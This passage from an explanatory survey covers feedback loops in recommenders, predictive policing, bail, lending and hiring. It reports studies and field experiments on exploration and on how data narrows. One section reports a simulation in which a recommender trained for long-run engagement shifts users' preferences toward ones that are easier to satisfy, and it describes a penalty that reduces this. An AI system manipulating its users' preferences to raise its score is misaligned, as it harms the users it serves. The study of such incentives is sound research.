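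Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 items, showing five at each of 5,000 steps, and drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Under this rule, interest runs away only for items with a positive δ, although they state that it does so for every item. When δ is negative, clicking reduces interest and ignoring the item increases it, so interest returns towards zero. With δ = −0.01, interest would eventually spend about 95% of the time within 0.2 of zero. It would still count as weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of unlikely responses would sometimes carry it past any bound. One can therefore infer little about a user's experience from the weak condition.

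The table lists five ways of choosing items, ordered from the fastest drift in interests to the slowest. The last column describes a further test in which new items kept arriving.

| Method | What it shows | Did new items stop the drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Items with the largest δ | No |
| Oracle | Items with the highest current interest, known exactly | No |
| Thompson sampling | Items that look best after a random draw that reflects uncertainty | Only if they arrived at a steady rate |
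| UCB | Untried items first, then those with the best average plus a bonus for few trials | Almost, even if they arrived more and more slowly |
| Random | Any items | Yes, even if they arrived more and more slowly |

Exploration slows the drift by spreading attention over more items. The random recommender shows each of the 100 items about once in 20 steps, while the oracles keep showing the same few. But a little exploration can speed up the drift. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the oracle's estimates, interests drifted faster because the oracle occasionally showed an item in which the user's interest grew more quickly, and then kept showing it. Larger errors slowed the drift again.

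The optimal oracle ignores whether a user's interest is rising or falling, so it also keeps showing some items the user has come to dislike, which get few clicks. This makes it different from a recommender that plans for long-run engagement, although it may look like one and Jiang and colleagues describe it that way.

### A recommender that plans over users' futures

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a recommender that planned for engagement. The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and engagement was higher when an item pointed in a similar direction. Users' preferences started near 130°, but users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. Users also adapted their preferences to the content they expected to see,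 even though this reduced their present enjoyment. The recommender could therefore increase later engagement by shifting users' preferences to a part of the circle where they were easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the long run. They also trained versions of both with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

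| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that had no value under their initial preferences. The two unpenalised recommenders differed only in their planning horizon, so the difference in results is good evidence that the long-run one acted on an incentive to change its users' preferences. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less. Its shift was a by-product, like the basic drift in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service.

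The penalty added the second and third scores to the training objective. The long-run recommender then got less engagement than the myopic one but had by far the highest sum. Because it was trained to maximise that sum, the result shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on initial preferences can also give a recommender an incentive to keep people's tastes from changing, which is also undesirable.

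Real designers can't see users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from simulated histories of what users saw and chose. They then trained recommenders on users simulated by that model. The penalised long-run recommender's sum was 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached by training on the true users. The model was less accurate for the unpenalised long-run recommender, estimating its sum at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. To use the method, a designer must know how people choose from a list given their preferences, though it still worked with some error in that knowledge.

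Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a set-up in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment therefore shows that such a recommender can find and use the incentive, but it does not estimate how often real recommenders do.

### How much depends on the simulated users

Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule, under which each showing changes interest from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, interest settles at 1 with repeated showings. If k = 0.1, its distance from the balance point grows by 10% with each showing, without limit. The same recommender is harmless in the first case and drives interest to an extreme in the second, so applying either result to real people would require measuring how they respond to repeated exposure.

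The assumed user response also determines which actions benefit a recommender that plans ahead. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a recommender trains in a simulator where users leave early if the content lacks variety, so planning ahead favours showing more varied content. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users never leave and some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so planning ahead favours pushing all users towards the same preferences.

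Some recent simulations use language models instead of formulas to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a profile that a language model had written from a real person's Amazon history. They simulated 5,000 users for office products and 20,000 for toys, and retrained the recommenders after each of 15 rounds. Two of the four recommenders were generative, meaning they represent each item as a sequence of codes and write out the codes of the items they recommend. The other two scored each item separately. The generative ones generally kept recommendations more varied, and different users' recommendations became alike more slowly, but the codes they generated could still become concentrated on fewer values over the rounds. Larger generative models kept more variety.

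A language model can give reasons for its choices and react to product descriptions, which the earlier formulas can't do. But Yang and colleagues decided the most important parts of its response. Each user had to choose one item from the recommended list in every round, so a bored user couldn't leave or look elsewhere, and all the new training data came from items the recommender had already favoured. The users' profiles changed only at set intervals and stayed tied to the original history, which limited how far preferences could drift. The comparison between recommenders is more informative than the absolute amount of narrowing, since all four faced the same artificial users. Even the comparison could change if real people respond differently to the two kinds of recommendation.

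*EchoTrace* (2026) relies less on invented behaviour. It adds a chosen fraction of recommended items to the training data and fills the rest with real user activity from the same period. This keeps the timing and amount of activity realistic, but the simulated recommendations can't affect the real part of the data. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes earlier attempts to simulate filter bubbles with language-model users as limited in depth.

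### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing programs affect the data they later receive, because police record crime where they patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments. The algorithm is adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks and uses earlier crime records to predict each day's crime in each small area.

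Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime happened in Oakland, California, by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. By this estimate, rates of drug use were fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. When they ran the algorithm on police records for each day of 2011, it targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

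That disparity came from the existing records, without a feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data the algorithm used later. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas then rose relative to other areas. The size of this effect depends on the 20% figure, which they did not measure from actual patrols.

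Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that even if the records were representative at first, the feedback loop would make them unrepresentative. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, explains that he and Lum chose drug crime because health surveys provided a measure of it that did not come from the police.

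### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. One officer patrols two districts, and the urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

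If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn model need not converge to an equal split of patrols. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in ten chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 95% of the patrols. When it starts with a longer history, the final split stays close to the one in that history. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Even if their true rates had been equal, the model would have kept sending about 62% of patrols to the first area, give or take three percentage points.

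If the rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 even if the rates are 10% and 11%, but with such a small difference it could take extremely long. If the two counts start equal and grow at their expected rates, the 11% district reaches 90% of patrols only after the other district's count has grown about 3.5 billion-fold. Discarding old records speeds this up, because the split no longer depends on the early ones. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Within 1,000 simulated days, Oakland's busiest area was getting all the patrols, whether it was paired with the second busiest area or a random one. Its estimated drug use justified only 57% of the patrols in the first case and 61% in the second.

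Ensign and colleagues correct the records by discarding some of the crimes that officers find. If a district gets 90% of patrols, the program discards 90% of the crimes found there. Suppose an officer has a 20% chance of finding a crime on each visit to district A and a 30% chance in district B, so B should get 60% of the patrols. The table shows the expected results of 100 days at three splits of the patrols.

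| Days in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | B's share of crimes found | Records kept for A and B | B's share of records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 12 and 12 | 50% | 4.8 and 7.2 | 60% |
| 40 and 60 | 8 and 18 | 69% | 4.8 and 7.2 | 60% |
| 10 and 90 | 2 and 27 | 93% | 1.8 and 2.7 | 60% |

Without the correction, even the right split doesn't last, because sending 40% of patrols to A and 60% to B produces 31% of records from A and 69% from B. With it, 60% of the new records kept are from B, whatever the current split. If s is A's share of patrols and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the program keeps new records from A and B in the ratio s × λ_A × (1 − s) to (1 − s) × λ_B × s, which simplifies to λ_A to λ_B. Ensign and colleagues note that the program could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. Like the reweighting used in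 active learning, this weighting can't help with a district that officers never visit.

Whether sending everyone to B is an error depends on the aim. If crime rates are fixed, it finds the most crimes, 30 in 100 days compared with 26 under the proportional split. The urn follows a fixed rule and has no score to maximize, so the runaway is a by-product of the rule. But a program scored on discovered crimes would have an incentive to produce the same result.

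### When the correction is not enough

Police also learn about crimes from residents' reports, including from districts without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the example, B eventually gets about 65% of patrols instead of 100%, but the correct share is 60%. Correcting only the discovered crimes, and counting in full the reports from districts without a patrol, brings B's share to 60%.

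Ensign and colleagues then filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm in the same way, without changing the algorithm. Over 300 simulated years, the predictions from unfiltered data varied wildly and did not settle at the right split. Those from filtered data were still noisy but stayed close to it.

This success depends on reports and discoveries both reflecting true crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues in which residents of some districts reported a smaller share of crimes. The models predicted fewer hotspots in those districts regardless of the actual crime rate, even though the simulation included no patrols. Discounting by patrol share can't correct such data, because the missing records don't depend on where officers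 went.

In another simulation that Semsar and colleagues review, based partly on data from Kent in England, crime was distributed at random and police went to the ten areas with the highest predicted crime. Clear hotspots appeared within 48 days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. The ten-area limit may have contributed, since some areas had to go without police even if all looked equally risky.

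Semsar and colleagues' own simulation compared predictive policing in Baltimore with the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. Over 300 days, the predictive methods were more accurate and less biased on average, but their bias grew faster, so they could eventually become more biased than the older practice. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and one of the simpler methods sent more officers on average to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. The direction of the bias depends on the city and the records used.

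## Measurements of recommendation, lending and hiring systems in use

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 600 default. The default rate among approved borrowers is 5%, but the rate among all applicants could be between 3% and 43%, because nobody knows whether the other 400 would have defaulted. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name. A video platform faces it too, since it has data only on how people responded to the videos it showed them.

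Researchers can recover some of the missing information in three ways. A company can run a randomised experiment, showing people things its system would not have chosen. Where similar cases are assigned by chance to strict or lenient decision-makers, researchers can use the lenient ones' records to learn something about the people the strict ones turn away. Outsiders can audit a system by feeding it artificial users or applications and recording what it does.

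### Why an ordinary experiment misses the benefit of exploring

Companies usually test a change to a recommender with an A/B test, which gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why such tests often find that exploration has no effect or does harm. Both groups draw on the same videos and the same data. When users in the exploration group discover a good new video, the system starts recommending it to everybody, so the comparison group shares the benefit without being shown the bad videos that exploration also tries.

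Suppose exploring lowers a user's own satisfaction by 1 point, but the discoveries would raise everyone's satisfaction by 3 points if all users explored. In a test where 5% of users explore, the discoveries might raise satisfaction by 0.15 points in both groups. Satisfaction then falls by 0.85 points in the exploring group and rises by 0.15 in the other. The test shows a loss of 1 point, although giving the new version to everyone would produce a gain of 2.

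Su and colleagues' remedy was to split the videos as well as the users. On one of the largest short-video platforms, they gave each group of users its own random share of the videos, keeping all of a creator's videos in the same group. Each group's share of the videos matched its share of the users, so 5% of users would get 5% of the videos. If 5% of users had explored the whole collection, each video would have received only a twentieth of the exploration it would get with all users on the system.

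One group used the existing system, which had no explicit exploration. In the other, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. A video was no longer eligible for these slots once it had received a set number of positive responses. Su and colleagues counted only the responses it received after that, so the extra exposure couldn't directly inflate the results.

| Later positive responses | Period | Change in the number of videos that passed this level |
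|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The existing system had evidently been missing future hits as well as videos for small audiences. Viewers' time is limited, so the new hits probably drew some of their audience from established videos. The gap between the groups also widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring group making more videos that found an audience, which would mean that exploration also changed which videos were available to recommend.

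In a four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users, which the platform estimates with a model of survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the loss of discoverable videos, and the drop grew over time. Su and colleagues infer that a larger collection would raise satisfaction, but the experiment only removed videos, and they warn that the gains from adding more may level off.

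Another experiment comes closer to measuring the value of the information itself. Su and colleagues trained one copy of the ranking model only on data from exploring users and another only on data from ordinary users, then used both copies without any exploration. Users whose recommendations came from the first copy were more satisfied, and their advantage grew over three months. This experiment measures only the second period of the two-period choice, because other users had already borne the loss in the first period.

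Exploration does not always reduce user satisfaction at first. Su and colleagues also tested a version that ranks videos by a form of Thompson sampling. Over six weeks, its users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. But this gentler method led to less discovery, raising the number of videos that passed the 100 and 1,000 levels within seven days by only 5.3% and 5.7%.

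### A campaign that made a recommender explore

A platform can also explore unintentionally. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, study a short-video platform that wanted users to go to bed. The platform randomly chose a group of users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their total use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

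Luo and colleagues' explanation resembles the case of the seller stuck at one price. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it seldom showed those users celebrity videos and collected little evidence that it was wrong. The evidence it did collect was too weak to change its recommendations. The campaign supplied stronger evidence, and the recommender kept showing related videos afterwards.

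The platform assigned users at random, so the campaign clearly caused the rise. It may not have uncovered an existing interest, though, since some users may have come to like celebrity videos by seeing more of them. Luo and colleagues take the changes in users' feeds as evidence that the recommender's learning mattered, beyond persuasion or novelty. But a recommender would adapt to a new taste just as it would to an old one, so these changes don't show where the taste came from. In either case, better information about the users raised engagement and defeated the campaign's purpose.

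### Whether recommenders narrow what people watch

These experiments found things that recommenders had overlooked. The more familiar worry, which the writer Eli Pariser popularised as the filter bubble, is that recommenders lead people towards ever more similar content. An early test, Nguyen (2014), used data from MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive recommendations. It followed users' ratings in blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. It left out each user's first 15 ratings and the following three months, when people may have been rating films they had seen before joining.

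The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, as did the films that users rated. But users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks narrowed less than users who had taken none. Nguyen concludes that preferences naturally narrow as they develop and that recommendations can slow this narrowing. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar reproduce this pattern in a simulation and also find that recommendations make users more like one another.

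MovieLens users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who followed them may already have been more open to variety. A later Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), fits a model of viewers' choices and checks it against an experiment that randomly changed how prominent different categories were. According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would lower engagement by 16% and barely increase the variety of what people watch.

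The same work separates three reasons why people watch what a system recommends. They might have watched it anyway, any recommendation makes a title easier to find, and the system picks people on whom a recommendation will have an unusually large effect. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. The simulated recommenders in the last section went wrong because they did not account for this effect.

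In 2025 Netflix also compared its recommender with an older version. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days. One group kept the version in use at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, but the least popular titles hardly gained.

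Aridor and colleagues explain this by how much data is available on each kind of title. When a recommender has too little data to predict whether someone would like an obscure film, it recommends a hit instead. Better algorithms need less data to match films to viewers, which helps titles with a fair number of viewers, but titles with very few viewers still provide too little data. Su and colleagues' reserved slots helped items of this kind by collecting new data rather than making better use of existing data.

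The Netflix result is evidence against the idea that better recommenders must concentrate viewing on a few hits, but the experiment didn't compare recommendations with having none. Total viewing can also spread more evenly across titles without each person watching a wider variety. Because Netflix split its subscribers, not its titles, into groups, the experiment could have missed any benefit that reached both groups through shared data.

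Outsiders can seldom run experiments like these, which is why Netflix employees wrote the paper on Netflix's recommender and Google employees wrote the one on exploration. Outsiders can audit the systems instead. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues sent automated accounts to YouTube, where they began by watching the same videos as real people. Some accounts then kept copying those people, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest where the person being copied watched a lot of it. These viewers' own choices therefore did more than the algorithm to keep them on partisan videos.

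*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) contrasts a large study that found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes with another in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. The two results are compatible, because a chain of recommendations can lead to extreme content even if few people follow it that far, and people can watch different things for a few weeks without changing their political attitudes.

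### What strict and lenient judges reveal

A randomised experiment is harder to arrange when the decision is whether to jail someone. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues instead used differences in leniency among New York City bail judges who dealt with similar cases.

Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to return. An algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and 6 of the 10 it rates riskiest turn out to be people who failed to return. If the court had jailed those 10, it would have released 80 people, as the strict judge did, but with 12 failures instead of 15. This comparison doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants the algorithm ranked.

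Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. It could also reduce racial disparities. But an algorithm that jails fewer people must release some whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The estimate relies instead on how released defendants who looked similar in the records behaved. If the judges had noticed something in court that the records leave out, the gains could be smaller.

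The method would also work for a lender that assigns applications to its loan officers at random. In either case it depends on people being inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes this point about screening résumés. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes interview a kind of applicant they usually reject, and the outcome can show that their usual judgment was wrong. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm trained on such records can correct the recruiters' bias only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise the algorithm preserves the bias or makes it worse.

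When recruiters decide inconsistently, their choices act as accidental experiments that make a hiring algorithm trained on them more accurate. Replacing the recruiters with the algorithm can end those experiments, because later versions learn from applicants the first version chose. To keep learning, the firm then has to explore deliberately by selecting some applicants the algorithm would otherwise reject.

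### Hiring with an exploration bonus

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, estimate what would happen if a firm did so. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both started from the outcomes of interviews in 2016 and 2017, then worked through the applicants of the next 16 months in groups of 100, updating after each group. The standard algorithm picks the applicants that the firm seems most likely to hire. The exploring one ranks them by

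predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics are rare in the data so far. This is the UCB method from bandit problems, applied to job applicants. The table compares the algorithms with the firm's recruiters when both select the same number of applicants to interview.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees the firm would hire |
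|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants. The standard algorithm cut their already low share of interviews by more than half. The exploring algorithm raised that share well above 13%, though it was not designed to increase diversity.

The last column is an estimate because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues based it on applicants who were interviewed, giving more weight to those who resembled the algorithms' choices. This would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters had screened out poor candidates using information missing from the data. Li and colleagues could test for this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had screened this way, strict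 recruiters' interviewees should have done better than lenient recruiters' interviewees, but they did no better.

Another check avoids most of the guesswork by looking at applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned by chance to a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, the firm hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring algorithm scored above the median and 6.3% of the rest. Of the high scorers, 9.8% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 6.9% of the rest. The firm also hired 8.5% of the standard algorithm's high scorers, but only 4.5% of them were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of its low scorers.

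Simpler ways of widening the choice did worse or had odd effects. When Li and colleagues made the standard algorithm's selections match the make-up of the applicant pool, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, because it had to fill quota places even when few good candidates were available. Which applicants an exploring algorithm favours also depends on the characteristics its designer lets it use. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell to 14% and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. More than half of all applicants were Asian, so the algorithm had treated being Asian as a familiar characteristic. Without that information, many Asian applicants received larger bonuses for their less common education and work histories.

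The results provide less evidence about learning than the paper's title suggests. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. Each could update only on applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it learned only from those 5. The data therefore show that the bonus changes who gets an interview, with little or no loss in hiring, but not that the firm would choose better later because of what it had found out.

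Li and colleagues simulated Black applicants steadily becoming stronger candidates. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the standard one, which rarely selected Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers made a group's candidates weaker, the exploring algorithm soon selected fewer of them. One limitation is that the study defines a good applicant as one the firm would hire, so both algorithms inherit any prejudice among the firm's interviewers.

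Outside audits can expose an absurd rule, but they can't show how the rejected applicants would have performed. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one résumé screener that found the two things it favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at school.

### Who gains from exploring and who pays

The exploring algorithm would give the hiring firm about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, though these estimates are noisy and the two algorithms performed almost equally by the end of the period. Either algorithm would do better for the firm than its recruiters. Some applicants would lose interviews, since the Asian share of interviews would fall from 57% to 43%. An applicant with a familiar background can miss an interview because the firm would learn little from it.

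Firms seem more willing to explore when they can undo a mistake. *Exploration for Human Capital* finds that uncertainty about how well MBA graduates would fit an industry makes firms less likely to hire them, especially where dismissing and replacing people is expensive. Firms also value trial periods that let them assess that fit before they commit.

In lending, borrowers can bear part of the cost. Suppose a lender makes $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $600 on a default. For one group of applicants, it knows only that either 95% or 75% would repay, and that the two rates are equally likely. The expected loss is $5 a loan, so a lender that considered only the next loan would reject the whole group. Yet 100 trial loans, at an expected loss of $500, would almost certainly show which rate is correct. If it is 95%, the next 1,000 loans would earn an expected $65,000.

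The trial is an excellent investment for the lender. But if the group is the unreliable one, about 25 of the 100 borrowers will default and may then struggle to get credit, while the gains go to the lender and later applicants. Experimenting on a video platform burdens each viewer with only a few dull videos, but a court that released risky defendants to learn about them would be experimenting on their possible victims.

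### Neglect or incentive

None of these measurements shows a system narrowing its data because doing so raised its score. Two of the systems had an incentive to widen their data over the longer run but did not act on it. Users of the platform that Su and colleagues studied were more satisfied when its model trained on wider data, and the recommender in the sleep campaign had been missing videos that would have increased engagement. Li and colleagues' standard algorithm, by design, gives no weight to what it might learn from applicants when choosing among them.

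In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, planning for long-run engagement made a recommender shift its users' tastes further. The field experiments don't rule out this effect, because none compared a system that looks ahead with one that doesn't. Testing for it on a real platform would mean randomly assigning users to two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they plan, then measuring how much each group's tastes changed.

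How companies choose between versions of a system may matter as much as what each version maximises. Keeping whichever version wins an A/B test is an outer loop, like the one that copied the best-scoring learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. When the two test groups share their data, a version that explores tends to lose, much as cooperating stopped benefiting learners under context swapping. Splitting the content between the groups lets an exploring version keep the benefit of what it finds, but it would also favour a version that pushed creators towards videos whose success is easy to predict.
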